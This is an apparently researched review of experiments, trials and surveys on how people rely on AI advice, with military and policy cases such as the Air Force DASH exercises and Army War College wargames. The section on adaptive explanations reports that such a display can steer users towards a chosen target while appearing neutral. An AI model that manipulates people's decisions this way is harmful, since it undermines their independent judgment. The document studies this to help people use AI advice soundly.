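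Some participants saw the AI's recommendation at once. In the forced-thought designs, participants had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then update it. Others worked without AI. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
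| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forced-thought designs reduced overreliance (agreeing with the AI when it was wrong) by a quarter. People using them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ reliably, so there is no sign that choosing first works better than waiting half a minute.

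Across all questions, forced thought made no difference to accuracy. People must therefore have lost on the questions the AI got right roughly what they gained on the others. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the figures imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. A procedure of this kind raises overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate is higher than

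loss when the AI is right ÷ (loss when the AI is right + gain when the AI is wrong)

For the meals, the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21%. For the clearest findings in the X-ray experiment, it is 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or about 33%, and the AI there was wrong much less often than that. Both thresholds are rough because they are calculated from uncertain differences. They also weight every mistake equally, so a minister who fears one kind of mistake far more than another would need a different threshold. But they help explain why a procedure can protect people from an AI's errors without making their judgments more accurate. The minister's staff would seldom know whether their AI's error rate is above or below the threshold.

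People rated the forced-thought designs as more complex and liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. The more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong. An office that asks its analysts which display they prefer may therefore choose one that protects them less from the AI's errors.

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the benefit also depended on how much participants said they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more got the whole swap right 11% of the time with forced thought, compared with 2% when they saw the AI's answer at once. For the others, the rate rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Forced thought did help both groups pick the ingredient to remove, which was the easier half of the task.

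### Choosing which analysis to show

A language model can also analyze a recommendation, which might help people judge whether to accept it. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two tasks. In one, participants judged from seven facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, they judged from eight facts whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model made recommendations, which were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then explained how each fact might have contributed to the recommendation.

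One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw all of GPT-4's explanations at once, and a third saw them one at a time in random order. Among 284 participants, neither way of presenting the explanations reliably changed accuracy, overreliance, or how often people rejected correct recommendations (underreliance). The researchers suspect that the full set was too much to absorb and that the random order often delayed the most useful points.

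They then built an adaptive version, which works in three steps:

1. It uses the first experiment's records to predict how each explanation would affect a person's decision.
2. For each new case, it combines the recommendation with a prediction of what the person would decide alone. The result is a "target" decision, which tends to be more accurate than either of its ingredients.
3. It shows the explanations most likely to move the person towards the target, one at a time, and stops when another would not help.

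In a second experiment with 844 people, the adaptive version reduced overreliance on both tasks compared with every other way of presenting the recommendation. Li and colleagues report that, compared with the recommendation alone, it significantly improved accuracy only on the income task. Compared with the full set of explanations, it did so only on the reoffending task. It did not reliably reduce underreliance compared with the other presentations.

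It mostly worked by showing people explanations for one side. In the income task, 66% of the first explanations people saw supported the recommendation when the target agreed with it, compared with only 5% when the target disagreed. Li and colleagues call this a double-edged sword, because whoever sets the target can steer people's decisions.

That is a serious obstacle for the minister's office. The adaptive version could learn a good target because the researchers had many cases with known outcomes. No such record exists for troop build-ups on one border, so somebody would have to choose the target by judgment. The display would then steer the staff towards that person's opinion while looking like neutral analysis.

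### AI devil's advocates in groups

People deciding in groups may also go along with the majority or with a senior colleague. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could help by objecting. The 350 participants, in 120 groups of two or three, predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person first made a prediction alone. The group then saw a recommendation from a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case in an online chat and decided by majority.

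In four of the experiment's five versions, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as devil's advocate, opposing either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's recommendation. In the simpler versions, it posted three short challenges at the start and nothing more. In the interactive versions, it checked whether each message contained an argument about the case and, if so, whether that argument supported the position it was opposing. If both were true, it replied with a sentence or two questioning the reasoning.

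Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp made groups more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points, or half a case out of the eight each group judged. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047). The experiment compared four kinds of advocate with the control group, so even if none worked, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be nearly one in five, assuming the comparisons are independent.

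No version of the advocate reliably stopped groups from following RiskComp when it was wrong. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of RiskComp's training data, and RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. Groups' accuracy improved mainly on the other defendants.

Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. A current model might argue more convincingly than GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. But even with better arguments, if an advocate objects every time, its objections don't indicate when the group is wrong, so the group has to judge each one on its content. Some groups stopped trying, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own," when the advocate repeated itself.

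Participants considered the interactive advocates better than the simple ones. Yet those who worked with the most effective advocate rated their own performance lower than any other group did, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than people without an advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort. A minister's staff might think such a session went badly even though it slightly improved their judgment.

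### Speaking up for a junior colleague

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) aimed to help people who are afraid to disagree. The researchers formed 12 groups of four Korean participants, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a partner for a contract. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the ambitious one, and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a polite counterargument about every eight messages.

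On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the discussion and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the decision. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, did not change reliably. One junior participant felt less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI. A senior participant found the objections useful at first but increasingly ignored them. The tasks had no right answers, so nobody could check whether the decisions had improved.

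*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system the same research group designed to let the junior object anonymously. The junior sends the model a private message, and the model rewrites it and posts it as its own view. If no message is waiting, the model writes a counterargument itself. The others therefore cannot tell whether any particular objection came from a person.

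*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this relay in a larger experiment with 24 groups. Half the groups had the relay, and half had only the model's own counterarguments. Several figures for the second half match the 2025 results exactly, so these are probably the same 12 groups and should not count as a replication. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

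| | No AI (all groups) | Model's own counterarguments | Relay of the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe and more marginalised. They typed more, though this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One junior had expected an opinion to gain recognition when the AI presented it, and felt intimidated when it did not. The seniors did not know that the AI was passing on juniors' opinions. One explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the whole experiment, about 80% of group decisions matched the seniors' preferences.

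Some of the harm may have come from the design, since juniors had to wait for the model's next turn and sometimes missed the right moment. Also, only 12 juniors used the relay. Still, the seniors' comments show that at least some of them took the AI less seriously because no person was accountable for what it said. This bears on whether people would take an AI more seriously than a human devil's advocate because it seems impartial.

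In the minister's office, a junior officer might know from experience that the rail bridge cannot carry the brigade's heaviest vehicles. A colonel who hears this from the officer can ask how the officer knows, but may dismiss it as one more generic objection if a model posts it as its own concern. The seniors in the experiment might have listened more carefully if they had known a person could be behind the message, but in a group with only one junior, they would also have guessed who it was.

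### Numbers, labels, sources and several models

None of these experiments varied the number of rival explanations, for example by giving some people three and others ten. Li and colleagues came closest, in that the number of arguments people saw about a single recommendation varied. Their adaptive version showed an average of 3.0 arguments for income and 2.5 for reoffending, while people who saw them in random order went through nearly five. In a follow-up experiment, they made the numbers equal and the adaptive version still produced more accurate decisions, so the choice of arguments mattered.

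This is not a good reason to shorten a list of scenarios. Omitting a weak argument for a recommendation does little harm, but a shortened list of scenarios might omit the true explanation of the troop movement. A shorter display would be safer if the staff could still open the full list.

There is more evidence on attaching probabilities to an AI's answers. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but they did no better than people who saw only the recommendation and its reasons. In Sun's experiment, showing the AI's confidence made people more overconfident without reliably making them more accurate. Both experiments attached probabilities to single answers. With a list of scenarios, people could compare the probabilities and check that they add up to 100%. This might help, or it might just draw attention to the most probable scenario.

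Labels can affect judgment as much as numbers do. The radiologists in Fogliato's study could see the AI's exact confidence in each finding, as well as a red triangle that appeared when it reached 60%. Those who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings in which the AI had 55% to 59% confidence, and 48% of those at 60% to 65%. For those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI, the figures were 25% and 40%. A few points of confidence would hardly justify such a jump, so the triangle probably caused most of it. If a model's display marks every scenario above some cut-off as "likely", the choice of cut-off could affect the staff's judgment more than the probabilities do.

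The experiments also did not compare alternatives with and without visible sources. With sources, the staff could discover, for instance, that two reports of cancelled leave rest on the same intercepted message. But the freelancers in Recchia's study became more confident in an AI's answer after researching it online, even when the answer was wrong, so links might mainly reassure people.

None of them compared a list from one model with a list from several, either. Li's participants received material from two systems, but GPT-4 had instructions to explain the statistical model's recommendation, so it did not provide a second opinion. Different models often give similar answers, but readers might treat agreement among five models like agreement among five independent analysts. An experiment could easily measure this by giving two groups of analysts the same ten explanations and telling one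 group that they came from a single model and the other that they came from five. Any difference in confidence between the groups would then be due to the label.

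## Trials with officers, officials and military planners

Apart from the radiologists and some managers, most people in the experiments on AI advice were students or had signed up online. A minister's staff know their subject, answer for their mistakes and have often trained for years to decide under pressure. This may help them spot a bad recommendation, but may also leave them with less to gain from a good one. Armed forces and public agencies have begun testing AI tools on their own staff. Only some of these trials had a proper comparison group, and none gave officials a set of rival scenarios and checked whether they made better decisions.

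### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The civilians came from an earlier study in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. The comparison included only those aged 25 or under who had attended university.

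Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. The table covers the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

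| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice (share of all these rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice (share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice (share of all these rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow the AI's wrong advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. None of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference.

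Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets were harder to sway than the civilians, but they did not assign anyone to that education at random. West Point selects its students, who may have been harder to sway before they arrived. The two groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between. The researchers argue that the gap hardly matters because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. However, people's trust in AI could have changed in those three years, and only a new survey of civilians would show whether it did.

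The high figures for rejecting right advice are hard to interpret. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, then 45% of all rounds is about nine-tenths of the rounds in which it was right. People can't have needed correcting that often. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so the figure apparently includes many people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Cadets were probably right at first more often than civilians, as they were during practice. If so, cadets could have accepted more of the corrections they needed than civilians did, even though the totals are similar.

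Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of the time across all rounds) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). Civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Neither group responded very differently to the AI and the human analyst, so the errors may reflect how people take advice in general more than any special trust in machines.

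In this experiment, the description of the adviser did not indicate whether its advice was right, so the best policy was to ignore the adviser and look at the aircraft. In real life, it is sensible to heed a tool's test record, and people who change their minds more readily would do better with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The right answer was also visible in the picture. An officer reading an AI-written scenario about the neighbour's intentions has no picture to check it against, so the cadets' advantage may not apply to such scenarios.

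### Staff at a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the Central Bank of Ireland ran with 143 of its staff. Some staff answered questions about an insurance company's financial report, and others analysed a large set of insurance data. In each task, about half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest worked from the report itself or from a spreadsheet.

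| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers about the report (0 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Minutes spent on the report | 50 | 33 |
| Score on the data task (out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Minutes spent on the data | 32.5 | 33.5 |

The assistant made answers about the report 17% better and the work a third faster, but it made the data work 12% worse and saved no time on it. Part of the gain on the report came from how the bank graded the answers. On two questions, 35% and 25% of the people without AI wrote little more than "yes" or "no", which earned at most one point. The assistant usually wrote a fuller answer whether or not it was asked to. Adjusting for people's backgrounds and their scores on an earlier test reduces the gain from 0.32 points to 0.23.

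Staff chose which task to do, and many of the bank's data specialists chose the data task. They scored 91% without help, so the assistant had little room to raise their scores and much more room to lower them. In the report task, people who had done badly on the earlier test gained most. Both results fit the calculation that experts whose lists are already nearly complete gain least from longer ones. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, which could have affected the results in either direction.

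The results for individual questions are more relevant to the minister. The assistant helped when the answer was in one section of the report, but people using it did worse when a good answer required facts from many sections. Evidence about a troop movement is nearly always scattered like this. Newer models may be much better than GPT-4o at collecting such facts, but an office would have to test that on its own files.

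### Examiners who liked a tool that did not help

A trial in Colorado came closer to testing whether AI can suggest possibilities that a professional has missed. When someone claims unemployment benefits, an examiner must determine why the person left the job. The worker and the employer often disagree, so the examiner sends them questions. Researchers at Stanford built a tool that reads the claim, suggests topics to pursue and drafts the questions. It might suggest asking about an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift.

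In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight examiners worked through real past claims, using a generative AI tool in alternate weeks. Quality reviewers from the same agency then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight examiners rated the tool as useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them only four seconds per claim on average, which could easily be due to chance. They asked slightly more questions with it (4.3 instead of 3.8), and the reviewers did not reliably prefer the results. Examiners could quickly confirm with the tool that an easy claim needed little work, but on hard claims, editing the draft took up the time they had saved.

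Two examiners said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Their work without the tool had been weaker than their colleagues', and with it the gap disappeared. This suggests that added possibilities help most where coverage is poor. But the evidence comes from two people, and the researchers grouped the examiners by the examiners' own accounts of the tool.

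Without a control group, the agency could easily have reached a more favourable conclusion about AI. In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones examiners had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. They also preferred the questions from examiners working without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Those examiners may have been unusually skilled, had more time, or taken more care because they knew someone was watching.

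Claims contain private information, so the researchers used a small open model that could run on the agency's own secure computers. A stronger model might have helped more. A defence ministry has even more reason to keep its files on its own machines, so its staff may not get the best model either. The trial also measured the quality of the questions, not whether the right people received benefits.

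### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI-written courses of action with military staff in a series of two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and then try the tools in simulated combat.

The task in the second event, DASH-2, in July 2025 was to choose weapons for a set of targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff using their usual methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and an expert could miss their errors much more easily than absurd ones. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right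 sensor for the weather.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. This can be true even if some of its plans would have failed, because people's plans fail too. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that one correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

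If 70% of ten plans are valid, someone still has to identify the three that are not. If each check takes two minutes, an officer will spend 20 minutes on all ten, longer than the staff took to write three plans themselves. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Checking 300 plans at that rate would take ten hours. In practice, the tools ranked their suggestions and the officers looked at the top of the list, so the software also did much of the selection.

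The tools may still have widened the range of options officers considered. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when something needed investigating, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Mucheberger valued suggestions that he "wouldn't have otherwise thought of", but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Unfamiliar options can therefore give him more to choose from but make the choice harder, because he knows less about how they could go wrong.

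### What the 97% figure means

DASH-3, in September 2025, covered whole courses of action, such as planning an air strike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the most often quoted results from the series. The best tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were "viable and tactically valid". American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

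In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) caution that the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a consistent form and translated the written briefing for its software. The test was also a two-week sprint, not a full deployment. Richards and Arrington conclude that machines can quickly produce usable options once somebody has prepared the problem. At the minister's border, that preparation might be most of the work, since the facts arrive in pieces and some are deliberate deceptions.

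The gap had other causes too. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic weapons. They normally work with classified data about real equipment, but here they had to absorb about 20 pages of unclassified substitutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the best software remembered everything in the briefing, whereas people often forgot or misremembered it. That is a real advantage in a crisis, though only one of memory. Experienced planners who already knew the equipment might have done much better than 48%.

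The comparison also sets the best of several tools against ordinary human performance. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores makes the result look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of being viable, the highest score would typically be about 93%. A fair test would retest the winning tool on new problems.

Practice may explain some of the DASH crews' improvement when they used the tools themselves. According to ExecutiveGov, crews first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. They would probably have been somewhat faster the second time anyway. Such a comparison can be misleading, as the Colorado examiners showed when they beat the earlier standard without any AI. The Air Force could control for practice by having half the crews use the AI first.

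### Why viable plans are not better choices

A viable plan is one that could work within limits such as fuel, time and available forces. Commanders need such plans, but they usually need only one good one. Suppose a crew writes three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable. The chance that at least one is viable is

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86

One plan from the best tool would be viable 97% of the time. If the crew can recognise a workable plan, the gap between people and software is therefore 11 percentage points rather than 49. The true gap is probably larger, because a crew that forgets a fuel limit is likely to break it in all three plans. Still, the share of viable plans can greatly exaggerate the difference in what a commander can do.

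Viability also doesn't show whether a plan is worth carrying out. The minister's staff could receive ten plans for moving the brigade to the border, each with enough trains and fuel. All ten would be viable, but carrying out any of them would be a mistake if the neighbour were only holding an exercise and the brigade alarmed it. To judge the choice, someone has to compare sending the brigade with leaving it at home, and consider how the neighbour would respond to each.

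The participants did not treat the AI's plans as finished. Henley quotes Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called some of them "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. That is reassuring if officers find and fix the flaws, but a mostly correct plan can also anchor their thinking by giving them little reason to start again from a different idea. The Air Force did not report how often officers chose the best available plan, or whether they caught the bad ones.

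None of the DASH-3 tools was ready for planning staffs to use, according to Breaking Defense, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that can be carried out. Unless people caught its mistakes, software that was right 97% of the time at each step would complete all 13 without an error in only about 67% of cases (0.97¹³).

### The 2026 rounds

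In May 2026, the Air Force combined three kinds of tool, which recommended what could be done about a target, ranked the weapons or other equipment for doing it, and added the support needed to carry it out. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier but completed five or six in that time with the tools. The team had also had a week's practice, during which the software developers responded to their complaints.

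This round tested whether separate companies' tools could work together, and it provides little evidence about judgment. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that the Air Force was still analysing the data. Ohlund said the first results showed much faster decisions and the potential for many more viable options. The accounts of this round give no figures for how many plans were viable or how good the decisions were.

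Another DASH event followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again gives no figures for the quality of decisions. Ohlund said the organisers were moving from simple reactions to ambiguous problems in which officers must weigh trade-offs and there is "no perfect answer". Those problems are much more like the minister's, but they are harder to score because judges cannot just count errors when they disagree about the best decision. The organisers could ask experts to rate the decisions without knowing which crews had used AI, as the Colorado reviewers did, or play out each decision against a human opponent.

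### Officers who trusted a flawed plan

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. They provide more evidence about judgment than the DASH figures do, although neither had a control group. Both used Donovan, an AI system that ran GPT-4o.

One trial was a Pacific wargame for officers on a course in high-level staff work. One team was allowed to use Donovan from a certain stage of the game, and immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on the team's resources. About half an hour into play, the officers realised that it would not work. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the plan anchored the team's thinking and nearly made it lose the game.

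This is the closest example in these trials to the danger the minister's office faces. The plan came early, it was plausible, and trained officers built on it before checking it. But a human colleague's flawed plan might have had the same effect, and the officers did discover the mistake. Researchers could repeat the game with many teams, giving some the flawed plan from an AI, some the same plan from a colleague, and some no plan. The time each team took to abandon the plan would measure the anchoring.

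In the other exercise, Army strategists in training drew up American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they were not simply anchored to it. (Some models also recommended aggressive moves in the simulated crises without human players.) But the students never considered Taiwan, which was not mentioned in the scenario, in their papers or by the AI. An instructor noticed the omission at the end.

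Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, because it only predicts from past data. One omission is too little evidence for that. The students missed Taiwan too, which doesn't show that people are incapable of such reasoning. GPT-4o was also much less capable than the models of 2026, and the students might have received a different answer if they had asked what their proposal left out. The exercise does show that people and a model can overlook the same thing, in which case the model's agreement is falsely reassuring. The instructor, who had seen other classes' work, helped by noticing what had changed.

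The two researchers describe their evidence as anecdotal. They advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI, which amounts to making an independent first judgment. This would at least have given the team in the Pacific game a plan of their own to compare with Donovan's, which might have helped. It probably would not have helped the strategists, whose first thoughts had the same gap.

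### Time spent questioning the AI

The officers in the Pacific game questioned the AI too late. In the wargame that Johnson mentions, by contrast, leaders put off decisions to examine the AI's reasoning. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held that game, about a crisis over Taiwan, in 2024. Whether such delays do harm depends on what leaders learn from their questions and what they lose by waiting.

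Suppose an AI advises the minister to send the brigade tonight, and there is a 20% chance that this is a mistake. A day of questions would uncover half of such mistakes and would never overturn good advice. It therefore gives the minister a 10% chance of avoiding a mistaken deployment. Say that a mistaken deployment costs 10 units, and that an attack before the brigade leaves costs an extra 100. The day of questions is worth its price if

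0.2 × 0.5 × 10 > 100 × (chance of an attack that day)

so the minister should wait if that chance is below 1%. If it is 3%, the brigade should leave tonight, unless the minister can ask the most important questions in a few hours. The calculation is also too kind to delay, because leaders who question everything will sometimes talk themselves out of good advice.

AI can save some of the time needed to look for faults. In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes to write their plans, and the best tool took less than one. A staff that spent the other 18 minutes looking for faults would decide as quickly as before. The Pacific team shows that officers will not necessarily use the time this way, so a commander might have to require it.

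A delay can also affect events outside the room. If the neighbour has no plan to attack, another quiet day may reassure its leaders and bring new evidence. If the neighbour is preparing an attack, the delay gives it another day to prepare. Commanders defending a ship against missiles may have no time for questions, but a minister considering a sixty-day deployment nearly always has some.

The Carnegie game cannot show whether its players were right to wait, because nobody knows how the same crisis would have gone if they had acted at once. Researchers could find out more by giving half the teams in such a game a sound recommendation and the other half one with a hidden flaw. Questioning the advice is worth the delay if teams then reject the flawed recommendation much more often than the sound one, but not if they reject both equally often.

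## Surveys and field reports on use and on lost independent analysis

Trials show how people use AI on a set problem over hours or weeks. Evidence on everyday use comes mostly from surveys, organisations' descriptions of their own methods, and press and official accounts of military operations. This evidence is closer to real policy work than most experiments, but it rarely compares people with and without AI.

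### What foresight practitioners report

In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. According to the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of these users, 63% (about 42% of all respondents) used it to develop scenarios. Some also asked it to suggest extreme scenarios or find blind spots in analyses written by people.

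In the private sector, 93% of respondents agreed that they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector. These are self-ratings, so the gap may partly reflect overconfidence among private-sector respondents. But public employees have fewer chances to practise, because security rules often stop them from giving internal documents to a model.

Users valued AI mainly for its speed. When they named its benefits, 39% mentioned saving time, 12% new ideas and only 7% better quality or wider scope. 30% doubted the quality of the output, calling it unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 10% worried about AI's dependence on English-language, Western and historical material. That could reduce coverage in the minister's case, since a model trained on little material from the neighbouring country may omit an explanation that would be obvious there.

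Time savings were modest for most users. The World Economic Forum puts them at 10–15% for people who use AI mainly for research and summaries. But in UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, the management professor George Shinkle describes a 20-minute AI conversation as the new start to what used to be a two-day meeting. Both could be right, since writing the scenarios is only part of the work.

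Among respondents who had used AI for foresight, 43% considered it highly useful or essential, compared with 16% of those who had not. The World Economic Forum concludes that experience makes people value AI more. But people who tried it and found it useless may have stopped, and those who expected it to help were probably the first to try it.

The survey cannot show whether AI improves decisions. Its respondents mostly produce scenarios for others, and nobody compared decisions based on AI-written scenarios with decisions based on human-written ones. A foresight team could save a week and be pleased with its scenarios while the minister who reads them becomes overconfident. The respondents also belonged to professional foresight networks, so their habits may differ from those of ordinary policy staff.

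Individual success stories have a similar weakness. Shinkle recalls a manufacturer whose executives had ignored bland accounts of supply problems. An AI-written worst-case scenario of a year-long blockade finally persuaded them to invest in local suppliers. The story shows that a vivid scenario can lead to action, as the experiments on imagined events suggest, but not that the investment was wise or that the executives had a realistic idea of how likely a blockade was.

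### The OECD's instant scenarios

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, published in December 2023, describes one public-sector method in enough detail to copy. Two staff members needed scenarios for strategy meetings and had only minutes to do work that normally takes weeks. One meeting was about communications, and the other was about a research programme whose partner faced political change.

They spent about half the available time on preparation without AI. They defined the purpose of the exercise and mapped their own organisation, the people and bodies it dealt with directly, and wider factors such as elections. Then they gave a chatbot seven prompts, correcting each answer before they went on:

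1. Study the background information.
2. List the organisation's most important objectives.
3. List changes among the people and bodies it deals with that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List the most surprising and significant changes in the wider world that could do so.
5. Combine these into four contrasting stories, each with a catchy name.
6. Write two questions for each story that the organisation should ask itself now.
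7. Put everything in a table, with opportunities, threats and possible changes to the organisation's activities.

In the minister's office, the third prompt might produce a scenario in which an ally closes its railways to the brigade, and the fourth might produce a banking crisis in the neighbouring country. The fifth could combine the two, leaving the neighbour desperate and the brigade stuck at home.

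The two staff members' prompts leave some of the thinking to the model, which proposes the objectives, disruptions and questions, although they hold that AI "writes for you; it doesn't think for you". Users add their own predictions and signs of change only after seeing the model's lists. An office that wanted an independent first judgment would write its own lists before the second prompt.

The third and fourth prompts also ask only for disruptions, and the fifth turns them into stories. This helps challenge a plan, but readers may overestimate the likelihood of disruption. The minister's staff could add a prompt for developments that would make the brigade unnecessary.

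The OECD staff members call the method experimental and unproven, and intend it for experienced futurists who can recognise nonsense. They advise users to check for invented facts and prejudice, disclose the use of AI and follow confidentiality rules. Confidentiality is a serious constraint for a defence ministry, because the first prompt calls for a description of the organisation and its situation.

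They consider the results good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues who know the scenarios are fictional, but say official publications would need a thorough review first. They think scenarios written by people have special value when the writing itself makes participants reflect. They do not report whether the scenarios changed any decision at their own meetings, so their account is an example of the method in use, not evidence that it works.

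### Whether people feel that an AI-written scenario is theirs

Foresight specialists have long worried that managers will ignore scenarios they did not help make. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tested a way to involve managers. Ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, spent a day working on the future of recycling.

The managers first discussed two scenarios that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT 3.5. Then they split into two groups to outline scenarios of their own. Each group chose one of 288 combinations from a table that listed seven themes, such as energy supply and responsibility for waste, with two or three possible directions for each. A facilitator gave the choices to ChatGPT, which wrote the drafts while the managers attended a presentation. The facilitators revised the drafts, and the groups discussed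 what the company would need to do in each future.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. On a scale from 1 to 5, five gave a 4 to the statement that creating a scenario had made them start to feel ownership of it, and one gave a 3. They rated ChatGPT's contribution higher, at an average of 4.3, and the clarity of the method lower, at 3.5. One respondent remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios.

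The managers may therefore have felt some ownership even though they did not write the text. But no comparison group wrote its own scenarios or received finished ones, so the survey cannot show whether AI increased or reduced that feeling. The managers might have felt the same if a consultant had written up their choices. The four who did not reply may also have been less enthusiastic.

Ownership could become a problem if people favour their own scenario. Persson and colleagues asked which of the four scenarios best captured the possible future, and three of the six respondents chose the one they had helped create. The researchers take this as a sign that creating a scenario did not bias people towards it. But if people chose at random, only a quarter would be expected to pick their own, and six respondents are too few to establish or rule out a bias.

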